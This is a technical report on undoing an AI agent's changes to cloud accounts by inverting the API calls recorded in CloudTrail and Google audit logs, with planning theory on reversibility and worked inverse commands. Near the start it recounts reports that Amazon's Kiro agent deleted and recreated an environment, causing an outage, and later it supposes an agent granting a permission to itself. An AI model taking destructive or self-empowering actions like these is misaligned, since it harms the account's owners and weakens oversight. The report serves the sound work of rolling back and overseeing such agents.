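# Undoing an AI agent's cloud changes by inverting the API calls in audit logs

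## Cloud API calls, audit logs and agents that change hosted resources

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage, databases and networks. Customers create, change and delete these resources by sending requests, or calls, to the provider's application programming interface (API). A resource can be a virtual machine, a storage bucket, a firewall rule or a role with certain permissions. AWS and Google Cloud both keep an audit log, which records calls that reach the API. AI agents, which are programs that use language models and software tools to carry out tasks, now make these calls too, and the people responsible for the account sometimes want the resulting changes undone. One way to do this is to go through the log and reverse each of the agent's calls with another call.

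In December 2025 a tool that AWS customers use to monitor their spending went down. The Financial Times reported two months later that the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper, the agent's course of action was to "delete and recreate the environment". Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters on 20 February 2026 that an AWS spokesperson had confirmed a December outage of a cost-management feature. The Decoder notes that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, and that Amazon employees also described a second incident involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

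Amazon disputes most of this. In a public reply to the newspaper, it blames user error, a misconfigured role, and argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon says the damage was limited to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic Regions, and that no customer inquired about it. It calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". The company also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

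The two accounts can be reconciled. Amazon rejects AI as the cause, but it doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted an environment, and Kiro could have done so through a role with too many permissions. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review may prevent another deletion, but it can't restore an environment that is already gone, and Amazon doesn't describe in its reply how the engineers rebuilt this one.

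### Every route ends in an API call

People usually make API requests with tools rather than by hand. They use the provider's web console, a command-line tool, or programs written with a software development kit (SDK), a library that wraps the API for a particular programming language. Larger teams often use infrastructure as code: they describe the resources they want in text files, and a program such as Terraform works out which API calls will make the live account match the files. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, observe that all of these methods go through the API because it is the lowest layer at which anyone manages cloud resources.

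An AI agent with a terminal can run the command-line tool or Terraform just as an engineer would. It can also go through a server that speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between AI models and outside tools. AWS made its managed MCP server generally available in May 2026, and by then the server covered every AWS API, according to InfoQ's *AWS MCP Server Reaches GA with Full API Coverage and IAM-Based Governance* (2026). AWS says on its security blog that agents can call over 15,000 APIs this way. An agent with broad permissions can therefore do nearly anything to an account that the account's owner can.

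Because of this convergence, a single log covers changes made through the console, scripts and agents, which makes it easier to reconstruct what happened. NSync, a program by Yang and colleagues, relies on this. It takes the logged calls behind a change made outside Terraform, uses a language model to infer the change's purpose, and edits the Terraform files to match. In 372 test scenarios across five Terraform projects, at least one of NSync's three attempts was right 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. On a single attempt, NSync was right 80% of the time on average and the Claude agent 49%.

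That is decent evidence that logged calls, read together with the existing Terraform files, contain enough information to work out what somebody changed. Undoing the change is harder in one respect, because it requires knowing the state before the calls, which the live account no longer has. NSync needs the state after the calls, and it can look that up in the live account if the log is unclear.

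### What an audit log holds

AWS's audit log is CloudTrail, and Google's is Cloud Audit Logs. AWS calls a single record an event and Google calls it a log entry; this report uses "audit entry" for both. According to the *Welcome* page of AWS's CloudTrail API reference, the recorded information includes the caller's identity, the time of the call, the address it came from, the request parameters and the response elements that the service returned. The parameters usually include the target of the call, and the response elements usually include the identifier of a newly created resource. Google's entries are broadly similar, but their fields differ in ways that matter a good deal for reversal.

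Entries in CloudTrail's log files are in no particular order, as AWS warns in its guide to logging agent activity, so a reader has to sort them by time before reconstructing a sequence. The logs also include many calls that need no reversal, such as those that created and then deleted the same resource.

Whether a call is logged depends on whether it uses a control-plane or data-plane API. Control-plane APIs create, configure and delete resources, while data-plane APIs read and write the contents of those resources. For example, creating a storage bucket or a database table is a control-plane operation, while putting a file in the bucket or updating a row in the table is a data-plane operation.

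AWS calls entries for the first kind "management events" and entries for the second kind "data events". AWS's *Logging management events* gives attaching a permissions policy to a role and creating a subnet as examples. The examples in AWS's *Logging data events* include reading, writing and deleting objects in S3, its file storage service, and running a function on Lambda, its service for short programs. Requests to encrypt or decrypt with AWS's key management service also count as management events, even though they don't change any configuration. These requests make up more than 99% of that service's entries.

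CloudTrail records management events in every AWS account by default. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, this record covers the past 90 days and cannot be edited. It does not include data events. To record those, or to keep any events for longer than 90 days, a customer has to set up a trail, which copies entries into a storage bucket. The customer also has to select data events explicitly and pay extra for them. A third option, CloudTrail Lake, can hold entries for about ten years, but AWS closed it to new customers on 31 May 2026, as announced in *CloudTrail Lake availability change*.

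Google divides things up slightly differently. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* sets out four logs:

- Admin Activity covers calls that modify the configuration or metadata of a resource. Google always writes it, and customers cannot turn it off.
- Data Access covers calls that read configuration, along with calls that read or write the customer's own data. It is off by default, except for the BigQuery data warehouse, because it can grow very large.
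- System Event covers configuration changes that Google's own systems make, for instance when autoscaling adds a virtual machine to a group. This one is always on too.
- Policy Denied covers requests that Google refused because they violated a security policy. It is on by default, though customers can choose not to store it.

The defaults for the calls that an agent might make come out as follows.

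| Kind of call | Example | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes configuration | Delete a virtual machine | On | On |
| Reads configuration | List virtual machines | On | Off, except BigQuery |
| Reads or writes stored data | Overwrite a file in a bucket | Off | Off, except BigQuery |

The first row matters most for reversal, and it is reassuring because both providers log configuration changes by default. The last row is a serious gap. If an agent deletes ten thousand files from an S3 bucket one by one and then deletes the empty bucket, the default event history will record the deletion of the bucket but not of the files. If data events had been switched on, the log would also include the files' names, but not their contents. An operator could use those names to find the files in a backup, but would still need the backup to restore them.

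The difference in the second row matters less, though it can still hamper an investigation. On AWS, an operator can usually see which resources an agent inspected before it acted, but Google Cloud doesn't log those reads unless somebody enabled Data Access logging beforehand.

A call through an MCP server involves two events to log, the agent's request to the server and the ordinary API call that follows. Logging the request is useful because it ties a change to an agent's session. AWS's sample entry for such a request includes a session identifier and the exact parameters the agent sent. But the sample has the category "Data", and the event history excludes data events, even though AWS recommends in its guide looking there for MCP activity. According to Google's documentation, its MCP servers write to the Data Access log, which an administrator has to enable. On either provider, an operator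 relying on the defaults should expect to find the change itself but should not count on finding the agent's request. That makes it harder to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's, especially if the agent was using an engineer's credentials.

### Why work backwards from the log

Operators would rather restore a snapshot from just before the agent started, or run a tested rollback script, than invert logged API calls. They turn to the log when they have neither.

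Restoring a backup brings back a saved state but also erases any good changes made after it was saved. Inverting logged calls doesn't require a saved copy and can preserve other people's changes, but it needs a source for each earlier value.

Yang and colleagues point out that a cloud account has no central record of its own state. Each type of resource has its own lookup calls, and an operator has to know that a virtual machine exists before querying it. After a deletion, the operator may not know what to look for in the live account. The audit entry for the deletion at least gives a name or an identifier, and an earlier entry, if it is less than 90 days old, may show how somebody first set up the resource.

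Teams that use Terraform have a better starting point. Their files describe what the account should look like, and rerunning Terraform pushes managed resources back towards that description, which is a crude form of undo. But Terraform cannot discover resources that other tools created, so a subnet that an agent made through the API would remain. The files are also often out of date. Engineers at a major cloud provider described in interviews with Yang and colleagues how they bypassed Terraform to apply emergency fixes, try out performance settings and turn on extra logging while debugging. Rerunning Terraform to remove an agent's change would remove those changes too.

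Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the broader case for being able to undo agents' actions in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define rollback infrastructure as the mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions and the interfaces through which people request this. Banks already have something similar for fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues argue that rollbacks have a practical advantage over many other proposals for governing agents because they help the first organisation that adopts them. An identification scheme for agents, for instance, is only useful once other parties recognise the IDs.

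They also raise two difficulties. The first is that some actions can't practically be undone, which leaves preventing them or making up for them some other way. The second is moral hazard, since developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents if undoing is easy. How much weight the second objection deserves in the cloud depends on how well the undo works. An operator who relies on the log to reverse any change, and learns during an outage that it can't, is worse off than one who never relied on it.

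Audit logs may not record enough to undo a change, because Google and AWS built them for security and compliance teams. Google says its audit logs answer "who did what, where, and when?", and AWS describes CloudTrail in almost the same words. Those details are most of what an auditor needs to know about a changed firewall rule, but reversing the change also requires the rule's previous settings.

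An audit log entry sometimes contains enough information to undo the call it records, though logs aren't designed for this. If an agent attaches a policy to a role, the entry names both, which is enough to detach the policy. Detaching it is an inverse call, meaning a call, or a short sequence of them, that returns the affected resources to their prior state, the values they held immediately before the agent's call. If the agent instead terminates a virtual machine, the entry identifies the machine, but AWS has no call that restores it. At best, an operator can build a replacement from whatever settings are available elsewhere, and it will have a new identifier.

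Most calls fall somewhere between these two cases. The question is what an operator can restore using only the audit log and the provider's API. The operator may query the live account and call any function the provider offers, including those for recovering deleted resources, but has no backup made for this purpose, no Terraform files and no notes from the agent.

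## What an inverse call needs

Automated planning is a branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. Long before AI agents managed cloud accounts, researchers in this field studied when one action can undo another. Their models are much simpler than a real cloud account, but they show precisely what someone must know to write an inverse call.

### Calls as changes to a set of facts

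Most of this work uses STRIPS, a formalism from 1971. In STRIPS a state is a set of facts. The facts in the set are true and all others are false. For a cloud account, the facts might include "role R exists", "role R has policy P" and "machine M is stopped". An action, which here means an API call, has three lists:

- pre(a), the preconditions, which are facts that must be true for the call to succeed
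- add(a), the facts that the call makes true
- del(a), the facts that the call makes false

If s is the state before the call, the state after it is

s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) − del(a)

In words, take everything that was true, put in the added facts and take out the deleted ones. Everything else stays as it was.

In AWS Organizations, a service for managing groups of AWS accounts, the AttachPolicy call applies a policy to an account. Suppose the model has two facts for policy P and account A, "A has P" and "A lacks P", exactly one of which is true at any time. STRIPS needs the second fact because a precondition can only require something to be true. AttachPolicy then requires "A lacks P", adds "A has P" and deletes "A lacks P". This precondition matches AWS's *AttachPolicy* documentation, which lists an error for attaching a policy that the account already has. The opposite call, DetachPolicy, requires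 "A has P", adds "A lacks P" and deletes "A has P".

### Invertible, undoable and rectifiable calls

Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, use three notions of reversal:

- An action is invertible if a single other action reverses it.
- An action is undoable if, whatever reachable state s it starts from, some sequence of actions leads from s′ back to exactly s. The sequence can differ from one starting state to another.
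- An action is rectifiable if some sequence leads to a state that is at least as good as s, meaning that it contains every fact in s and possibly some extra ones.

Invertibility is the easiest to check because it only requires reading the lists. An action a is invertible if it meets three conditions:

1. Each fact in add(a) is incompatible with some fact in pre(a), so the added facts must have been false beforehand.
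2. Each fact in del(a) is also in pre(a), so the deleted facts must have been true beforehand.
3. There is an action b that adds exactly what a deleted and deletes exactly what a added, and whose preconditions all lie within (pre(a) ∪ add(a)) − del(a), the facts that are certain to hold once a has run.

AttachPolicy passes because the fact it adds, "A has P", is incompatible with its precondition, "A lacks P", and the only fact it deletes is that precondition. DetachPolicy can serve as b because it requires only "A has P", which AttachPolicy has just made true, and it deletes that fact and restores "A lacks P".

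The idea of an inverse action comes from Koehler and Hoffmann's *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2000). They also proved that if every action in a sequence has an inverse and meets conditions like the first two, running the inverses in reverse order restores the original state.

An action can be undoable, meaning that some sequence of actions reverses it, without being invertible, meaning that a single action does. In ZenoTravel, a standard test problem about aircraft, flying to another city burns fuel. No single action returns the plane to its starting city with as much fuel as before, but the plane can refuel, fly back and refuel again. An operator can also reverse a call with a short sequence of calls, so the agent's calls only need to be undoable.

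Daum and colleagues consider rectifiability arguably more relevant in practice. They assume that adding true facts to a state never makes it worse, which holds in planning problems where no action or goal requires a fact to be false. It doesn't hold for permissions. Suppose the model has a fact for each policy that a role has, but none for the policies that it lacks. Giving the role administrator rights then adds a fact and deletes nothing, so by this standard the new state is at least as good as the old one and doesn't need to be rectified.

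The weaker standard makes more sense for harmless leftovers. For example, Daum and colleagues found that creating an autoscaling group was rectifiable but not undoable in Weber and colleagues' model of 35 AWS operations. Whether an operator should accept such a leftover depends on its cost and who can use it, which the definition doesn't cover.

### Values that a call overwrites

AWS's identity and access management service (IAM) has a similar call for roles, AttachRolePolicy. The *AttachRolePolicy* documentation lists an error for a role or policy that doesn't exist, but none for a policy that the role already has, in which case the call succeeds. Its only preconditions are therefore that the role R and the policy P exist. The call adds "R has P" and deletes "R lacks P", but the preconditions don't establish which of the two was true before. AttachRolePolicy isn't invertible, because DetachRolePolicy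 would remove P even if R already had it before the call.

Daum and colleagues call facts like these overwritten variables, which a call sets without its preconditions fixing their earlier values. Formally, these are the facts in add(a), plus the facts in del(a) that aren't in pre(a), minus any whose earlier value follows from the preconditions. AttachPolicy has none, while both of AttachRolePolicy's facts are overwritten. Facts that a call doesn't touch are its environment variables.

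An operator who has a record of one successful request and can query the live account can find everything an inverse call needs except the previous values of the overwritten variables. The request contains the target and the new values, and because the call succeeded, the operator also knows that its preconditions were true. The environment variables aren't in the request, but the operator can look them up because the call didn't change them (assuming nobody else has since). The operator can't look up the previous values of the overwritten variables because the live account now holds the new ones.

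A provider could put the old values in the response, but AWS doesn't for AttachPolicy or AttachRolePolicy. AttachPolicy returns an empty body, and AttachRolePolicy returns only a request identifier.

The same difference affects the undo plans in Daum and colleagues' method, which can include steps that observe a variable in the environment and then branch on its value. In a test problem about satellites, switching an instrument back on wipes its calibration, so the undo plan has to check where the satellite is pointing and turn it towards a calibration target. For overwritten variables, the method sets up a separate planning problem for every possible combination of earlier values, up to 2ⁿ for n facts. The action counts as undoable if all of these problems have solutions.

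Checking that a plan exists for each possible prior state is a good way to find out whether an API permits a reversal, but it isn't much help to an operator who has to carry one out. AttachRolePolicy is undoable in this sense. If the role lacked the policy before the call, the operator should detach it, and if the role already had it, the operator should do nothing. But the request, the response and the live account look the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell which plan to follow.

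Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, study a stricter property that is closer to the operator's position, which is whether one fixed sequence undoes an action in every state where the action can run. They prove that the sequence can only involve variables that appear in the original action's preconditions. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, give a short argument for this. If two states differ only in one fact that the preconditions don't mention, the action can run in both. A fixed sequence that then sets that fact gives it the same value in both cases, so it can't restore both original states.

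Morak and colleagues extend the result to actions that take parameters, as API calls do. If an action passes the test with one set of parameter values, it passes with all of them. An operator could therefore decide once that AttachPolicy has a fixed inverse and apply the rule to every policy and account.

A call that fails the test may still be reversible if information from elsewhere can stand in for a missing precondition. Chrpa and colleagues show that if certain extra facts held when the action ran, they can be added to its preconditions and the test run again. For AttachRolePolicy, an audit entry showing that an engineer detached the same policy from the same role ten minutes earlier would be enough, provided nobody reattached it in between. Most of the work in reversing an overwriting call is finding such evidence.

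Planning researchers could mostly ignore the problem. Koehler and Hoffmann knew of only one action in the common test problems that deletes a fact without requiring it to be true. It was "cuss", in a problem about changing a tyre, and they noted that removing it would make no difference. Cloud APIs have many such calls, because setting a value without first looking it up is convenient and most callers never need the old value again.

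### Four classes of call

Calls that change a cloud account fall into four rough classes, by which facts they set and how much the preconditions reveal about those facts.

A newly created resource has no prior state to restore, so the inverse call is a deletion and needs only the resource's identifier. When the provider chooses the identifier, it appears in the response. For example, AWS's CreateRouteTable request specifies a network, and the response includes the identifier of the new table, which holds routing rules for that network. A caller who creates a firewall rule on Google Cloud chooses its name, so the identifier is already in the request.

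A paired addition or removal adds items to a set or removes them, and the API has an opposite call that accepts the same details. Examples include attaching a policy to a role and adding virtual machines to an instance group on Google Cloud. The original request contains everything the inverse needs, as long as the call actually changed something.

Undoing an overwrite requires the old value. AWS's UpdateAssumeRolePolicy, for example, replaces a role's trust policy, the document that specifies who may use the role. The inverse is the same call with the old document, but the request contains only the new one. Similarly, a request to Google Cloud's setMachineType, which changes the size of a virtual machine, contains only the new machine type.

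A deletion call typically requires only that the resource exists and that nothing is using it, so all of the resource's settings are overwritten variables. A deletion can also destroy stored content, such as the files on a disk, and server-assigned values. An operator who knows the old value can reverse an overwrite, because the API has a call that sets it, but even complete knowledge of a deleted resource may not be enough to recreate it. For example, the request to delete an AWS disk contains the disk's identifier, but a caller can't ask for a new disk with that identifier. Only a restore call, where the provider offers one, can bring back the original identifier.

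An operator can find what each inverse needs in the following places.

| Class | AWS example | Google Cloud example | Target | Prior value | Server-assigned values to restore | Content to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | CreateRouteTable | firewalls.insert | Response on AWS, request on Google Cloud | Not needed | None | None |
| Paired addition or removal | AttachRolePolicy | instanceGroups.addInstances | Request | Request, if the call changed something | None | None |
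| Overwrite | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | instances.setMachineType | Request | Neither | None | None |
| Deletion | DeleteVolume | disks.delete | Request | Neither | Sometimes logged, but the caller can't set them | Neither |

A call's name doesn't always show its class. In almost every AWS Region, a customer who tries to create an S3 bucket they already own gets an error. In North Virginia, S3 instead returns a success code "for legacy compatibility" and resets the bucket's access control lists, which determine who can read and write to it, according to AWS's *BucketAlreadyOwnedByYou* documentation. The audit entry then looks like a creation but records an overwrite. If an operator tries to invert it by deleting the bucket, the deletion will fail if there are files inside, but if the bucket is empty, it will remove a bucket the agent didn't create.

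### Calls that succeed without changing anything

Paired calls are easy to invert wrongly because they look like the safest ones to invert. Suppose that in January an engineer attaches a policy to a role to let it read some files, and a reporting program comes to depend on that permission. In June an agent working on something else attaches the same policy to the same role. The call succeeds but changes nothing. An operator who later cleans up after the agent finds the audit entry and detaches the policy, which removes the permission the engineer granted and breaks the reporting program.

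Koehler and Hoffmann rule this case out in their proof. An inverse action restores the starting state only if none of the facts that the original action added were already true. AttachPolicy fails if the policy is already attached, so a success code guarantees that this condition was met. AttachRolePolicy succeeds even if the policy is already attached, so its success code doesn't show whether the call changed anything. By June, the engineer's January entry has also dropped out of CloudTrail's default 90-day history.

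AWS designs many calls to behave like this so that a program can safely resend a request when the network loses the response and the program doesn't know whether the request went through. Engineers call such requests idempotent. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists five calls in EC2, its virtual machine service, that are idempotent by default. It also lists dozens more that are idempotent if the caller includes a client token, a unique string that marks a repeated request as a retry.

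How much harm this does depends on the call. AssociateAddress, which gives a virtual machine a fixed public address, is idempotent by default, so undoing a repeated call could cut off a machine that had the address before that call. TerminateInstances is also idempotent, so if an agent terminates the same machine twice, an operator who builds one replacement per log entry ends up with two machines. Repeated creations do less harm. According to AWS's *Idempotency Support for Route Table and Network ACL Creation in Amazon VPC!* (2024), retrying CreateRouteTable with the same token returns the original table, so the worst outcome is a second deletion that fails because the table is already gone.

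Services differ in whether a successful call shows that anything changed, so an operator can't apply one rule to all of them. *Idempotence doing it more than once* (2025), an engineer's comparison of AWS services, lists starting and stopping a virtual machine in EC2 as idempotent, but not starting and stopping a database in RDS, the managed database service. A successful request to start a database is therefore good evidence that it wasn't already running, but a successful request to start a virtual machine may have changed nothing.

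Ordinary deployment tools can have the same problem. A user of Pulumi, an infrastructure-as-code tool, reported that renaming a policy attachment in the code left the role without the policy (brief-printer-34348, 2021). Pulumi appeared to create the attachment under its new name and then delete the old one. Presumably the creation had no effect because the role already had the policy, and the deletion then removed the only attachment.

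The best time to check whether a role already has a policy is before the call that attaches it. AWS does this in its C++ sample code for AttachRolePolicy, which first lists the policies attached to the role and stops if the new one is among them. If an agent runs code like that, its attachments are fairly safe to invert. For other agents, an operator needs separate evidence that the role lacked the policy before the call. Without that evidence, detaching the policy may break a working program, and leaving it in place may preserve a permission that the agent granted to itself.

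## What CloudTrail records and which inverse calls it yields

A CloudTrail entry is a JSON document, a text record of named fields. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes about thirty of them. Many, such as the details of how the caller's connection was encrypted, matter only to investigators. An operator writing an inverse call mainly needs nine of them.

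### The fields behind an inverse call

The eventSource field gives the service that received the call, and eventName gives the action. An operator needs both because services reuse action names. For example, Lambda and many other services have an action called TagResource. The inverse call has to go to the Region given in the awsRegion field, since each Region has its own virtual machines and networks.

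Logged action names don't always match those in AWS's API reference. According to AWS's Lambda guide, Lambda adds dates to many of its action names, so deleting a function is logged as DeleteFunction20150331. A program that looks up each logged action in a table of inverses has to strip the date first.

The requestParameters field contains the values the caller sent, and responseElements contains the values the service returned. For most read-only calls, CloudTrail removes the response. A careful agent often reads a setting before changing it, so the missing response would have contained the old value that an inverse call needs. AWS's *Logging IAM and Amazon STS API calls with Amazon CloudTrail* includes a sample entry for GetUserPolicy, which fetches a policy that sets a user's permissions. The entry contains the names of the user and the policy, but the response is null. AWS says in the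 same guide that the log includes the full response for calls that make changes, but in practice CloudTrail still removes some secrets and omits very large values.

Two fields help an operator decide which entries to ignore. The errorCode field appears when a call failed, and readOnly is true when a call could not have changed a resource. Neither filter is perfect. The readOnly field is optional and missing from some older sample entries, so its absence doesn't mean that a call was harmless. AWS also records GetSessionToken as not read-only, although the call only issues temporary credentials.

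The resources field can list the full identifiers of the resources involved and the accounts that own them. But this field is optional too, and AWS's sample entries for starting a virtual machine or creating a user don't have it, so the operator usually has to find the call's target in the request or the response.

The addendum field appears when an entry arrives late or when AWS corrects an earlier one. A correction includes the original entry's identifier, so an operator can merge the two and avoid undoing the same call twice. Late entries may include some of the agent's calls, which is a reason to read the log again before declaring a cleanup finished.

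### Undoing a creation

AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* includes an entry in which a user creates a key pair, a credential for logging in to virtual machines. Its relevant parts are:

```
eventName           CreateKeyPair
awsRegion           us-east-1
requestParameters   keyName: my-key
responseElements    keyPairId: key-abcd12345eEXAMPLE
```

For AWS's command-line tool, the inverse call is:

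```
aws ec2 delete-key-pair --region us-east-1 \
    --key-pair-id key-abcd12345eEXAMPLE
```

The tool would also accept the name, which is in the request, but the identifier from the response is safer. Suppose an engineer has since deleted the agent's key pair and created another one called my-key. Deleting by name would remove the engineer's key pair, and deleting by identifier would leave it alone. (Neither locks out someone who already has the private key, because machines launched with the key pair keep their own copy of the public key.)

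Operators can't choose the identifiers of many EC2 resources. AWS assigns an identifier to each virtual machine that RunInstances starts, and the request can't contain it. The same is true of most security groups, which are sets of firewall rules for virtual machines. A caller can name a new group, but outside the account's default network, later calls must use the identifier AWS assigned, according to AWS's *RevokeSecurityGroupIngress*.

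IAM is different because callers delete users and roles by name, but the response still helps identify the right user. In AWS's sample entry for CreateUser, the request contains only the name Richard, while the response also contains a unique user ID. Before deleting Richard, an operator can compare that ID with the live user's. If they differ, somebody has replaced the agent's user with another of the same name.

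### Adding and removing a firewall rule

AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress adds a rule for inbound traffic to a security group. AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to track security group and resource changes* contains an entry from 2019 for such a call:

```
eventName           AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress
awsRegion           us-east-1
requestParameters   groupId: sg-123456789
                    rule: tcp, port 998, from 192.168.0.0/32
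responseElements    _return: true
```

The opposite action accepts the same details:

```
aws ec2 revoke-security-group-ingress --region us-east-1 \
    --group-id sg-123456789 --protocol tcp \
    --port 998 --cidr 192.168.0.0/32
```

AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, which adds a firewall rule to a security group, has a paired call that removes the rule. AWS rejects a request to add a rule that the group already has, according to AWS's *AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress*. A successful call therefore shows that the rule was new, so an operator can remove it without deleting a rule that was there before the agent arrived. AttachRolePolicy, by contrast, can succeed without changing anything.

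The details in the revocation must match the existing rule exactly. AWS normalizes address ranges before storing them, so a caller who sends 100.68.0.18/18 gets a rule for 100.68.0.0/18. An operator who copies the range from the logged request may therefore use a form that AWS never stored. It's better to convert the range to its normalized form first, or to look up the rule in the live account.

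Engineers have automated this inverse for years. In *Event-Driven AWS Security*, the security researcher Rich (2016) wrote a function of about 100 lines that removes new inbound rules as their log entries appear. In limited testing it took ten seconds or less. AWS's *How to Automatically Revert and Receive Notifications About Changes* describes a similar function. These are good evidence that a program can turn a logged addition into a working inverse call, but additions are easier to undo than removals. Rich allowed the function to revoke rules but not to create them, so it couldn't have restored a deleted rule.

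Restoring a removed rule depends on how the caller specified it. If the caller gave the protocol, port and address range, the request contains enough to add the rule again, apart from an optional description. But a caller can also give only the rule's identifier, such as sgr-abcdefghi01234561, which can't be used to look up those details in the live account after the rule is removed.

The API response can fill this gap because it lists the removed rules. AWS's *RevokedSecurityGroupRule* describes the contents of the list, which include each rule's protocol, ports, traffic source and description. An operator could use this list alone to build the call that restores a rule.

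It is less certain that the list reaches the log. AWS says that CloudTrail shows full responses for calls that make changes, so the list should appear. But AWS's sample response for the revocation contains only a request identifier and a success value, as does the response in the 2019 entry above. An operator can check in a few minutes by creating a throwaway rule, removing it by its identifier and reading the log entry, and it's worth doing this before an incident.

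Even with the list, the restored rule will have a new identifier and no tags, which are labels that customers attach to resources. AWS suggests on its news blog that companies tag every rule that admits their gateway machine, so that engineers can find and update those rules if the machine's address changes. A restored rule without the tag would work until the address next changed, and then engineers searching by tag would miss it. Customers can choose to record resources' tags in CloudTrail Lake, but not for deleted resources.

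Revocations can also succeed without changing anything. In an account's default network, a request to remove a rule that doesn't exist produces no error. Inverting the logged call would then open a port that was closed before the request. The API response lists the rules AWS couldn't find, so an operator should check it before adding any back. In other networks, AWS returns an error and removes nothing.

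### Responses that contain the earlier state

For a few calls, AWS returns the earlier value in the response. When somebody stops a virtual machine, the response gives its current state, "stopping", and its previous state, "running" in AWS's sample entry. The inverse is to call StartInstances for each machine that was running before. A machine whose previous state was "stopped" needs no inverse call.

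The previous state also shows whether a successful request to start a virtual machine changed anything. The operator has to match machines by identifier because the response can list them in a different order from the request, as it does for the two machines in AWS's sample entry for StartInstances.

The previous state is less useful after a termination. In the sample entry from AWS's EC2 guide, the response to TerminateInstances shows that the machine was running, but the entry doesn't contain its size, disk image or network. The previous state can still reveal repeated terminations, since it should be "shutting-down" or "terminated" for a second attempt on the same machine.

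Many other calls return nothing, so responseElements is null. One of AWS's sample entries records a user named Jane being added to the group Admin. The request names both, so the operator can reverse it with RemoveUserFromGroup, but the entry doesn't show whether Jane was already in the group. The samples for DeleteFunction and DeleteBucket give only the name of the function or bucket, and their responses are null, so neither records the settings needed to rebuild the resource.

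### Turning logged values into a working call

A program usually can't copy the logged parameters straight into an inverse call, because CloudTrail and AWS's SDKs lay them out differently. For firewall rules, CloudTrail's layout differs from the Python SDK's in the following ways.

| Part of the request | In the log | In the Python SDK |
|---|---|---|
| List of rules | ipPermissions, then items | IpPermissions |
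| Protocol | ipProtocol | IpProtocol |
| Address range | ipRanges, then items, then cidrIp | IpRanges, then CidrIp |
| Another security group as the source | groups | UserIdGroupPairs |

Most of the differences are in capitalization and an extra layer called "items", which a general rule could handle. The last row needs its own mapping, since no rule about capitals would turn "groups" into "UserIdGroupPairs".

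Small omissions in this translation can leave a change half undone. The program in *Serverless Security Group Sentry*, published by the GitHub user spolisetti-creator, renames the logged fields and revokes the new rule. If a logged rule contains both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, the program translates only the IPv6 addresses and leaves the IPv4 access open. If the rule's source is another security group, the program looks for a list of addresses that isn't there and stops with an error.

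Requests also omit any value the caller left at its default. In AWS's sample entry for CreateRole, the request doesn't include a path, a kind of folder for roles, but the response shows that AWS set it to "/". This omission matters when an operator uses an old creation entry to rebuild something the agent deleted, because resending the request will apply the current defaults. It doesn't matter if the inverse is a deletion. The operator should use values from the response where available.

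A single task by a person or agent can produce several CloudTrail entries. Launching a virtual machine from one form in the web console, for example, can create a security group, add rules to it and start the machine, and CloudTrail logs each call separately. The timestamps in AWS's sample entries are precise only to the second, so they may not show which call came first. Conversely, Rich points out that one entry can contain several changes, such as firewall rules submitted together. Some console actions aren't API calls. CloudTrail gives them the type AwsConsoleAction, and an operator has to work out by hand which call, if any, would reverse them.

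### Entries that need no inverse

Failed calls are the most important ones to filter out, but the code in Serverless Security Group Sentry doesn't check for them. If an agent tries to add a rule allowing remote logins to a security group that already has it, AWS rejects the request as a duplicate, but CloudTrail still logs it. If the log entry includes the request parameters, as AWS's sample of a failed UpdateTrail call does, the program will revoke the original rule and lock engineers out of their machines.

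Checking errorCode catches most failures, but some services put error details inside responseElements. The check also catches EC2 dry runs, which test the caller's permissions without making changes and always return an error. A null response doesn't reliably indicate failure, because successful calls such as AddUserToGroup also have one.

Two CloudTrail entries can describe the same action. If an agent in one account uses a resource that belongs to another, CloudTrail can deliver an entry to each account. The two entries have different event identifiers but the same sharedEventID. An organisation that collects logs from all its accounts in one place should compare sharedEventID values before inverting any calls.

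The operator's own inverse calls will also appear in the log. In a post on its security blog, AWS describes a function that responds to any call that adds or removes a firewall rule. The function reports changes without reversing them, because reversing them would use the same calls and could trigger it again. A person working through the log by hand is unlikely to create a loop, but a cleanup program that runs twice could undo its own repairs. Running the program under a separate role makes its calls easy to exclude.

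### Changes that the agent causes indirectly

AWS services often make calls on a customer's behalf. CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code service, creates a group of resources, or "stack", from a single request. The stack in AWS's firewall example contains six resources, including a security group, a role and a Lambda function. An operator could find the log entries for these and work out a deletion for each, but deleting the stack is much simpler and removes all six. In such cases, it is usually better to invert the agent's own call and let the service undo the rest.

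This requires distinguishing the agent's calls from the service's. The userIdentity field, which describes the caller, can include an invokedBy value naming the service that made the call, but this value is sometimes missing. AWS presents its sample DeleteBucket entry as a call by an AWS service using a role, yet the entry has no invokedBy value, and its other fields make it look as though a person typed the command.

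Lambda functions can hide an agent's involvement more thoroughly. If an agent invokes a function that deletes a bucket, CloudTrail logs the deletion under the function's role. The invocation is a data event, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default, so an operator who searches the default log for the agent's role would find neither the invocation nor the deletion.

An agent's change can also cause AWS to make another change. Lambda functions often process messages from a queue through a link called an event source mapping, which Lambda can disable if it runs into errors, including missing permissions. If an agent removes a permission and an operator restores it, the mapping may stay disabled until the operator enables it with UpdateEventSourceMapping. CloudTrail logs the disabling by default for three kinds of source, but as a data event, so it won't appear in the 90-day event history.

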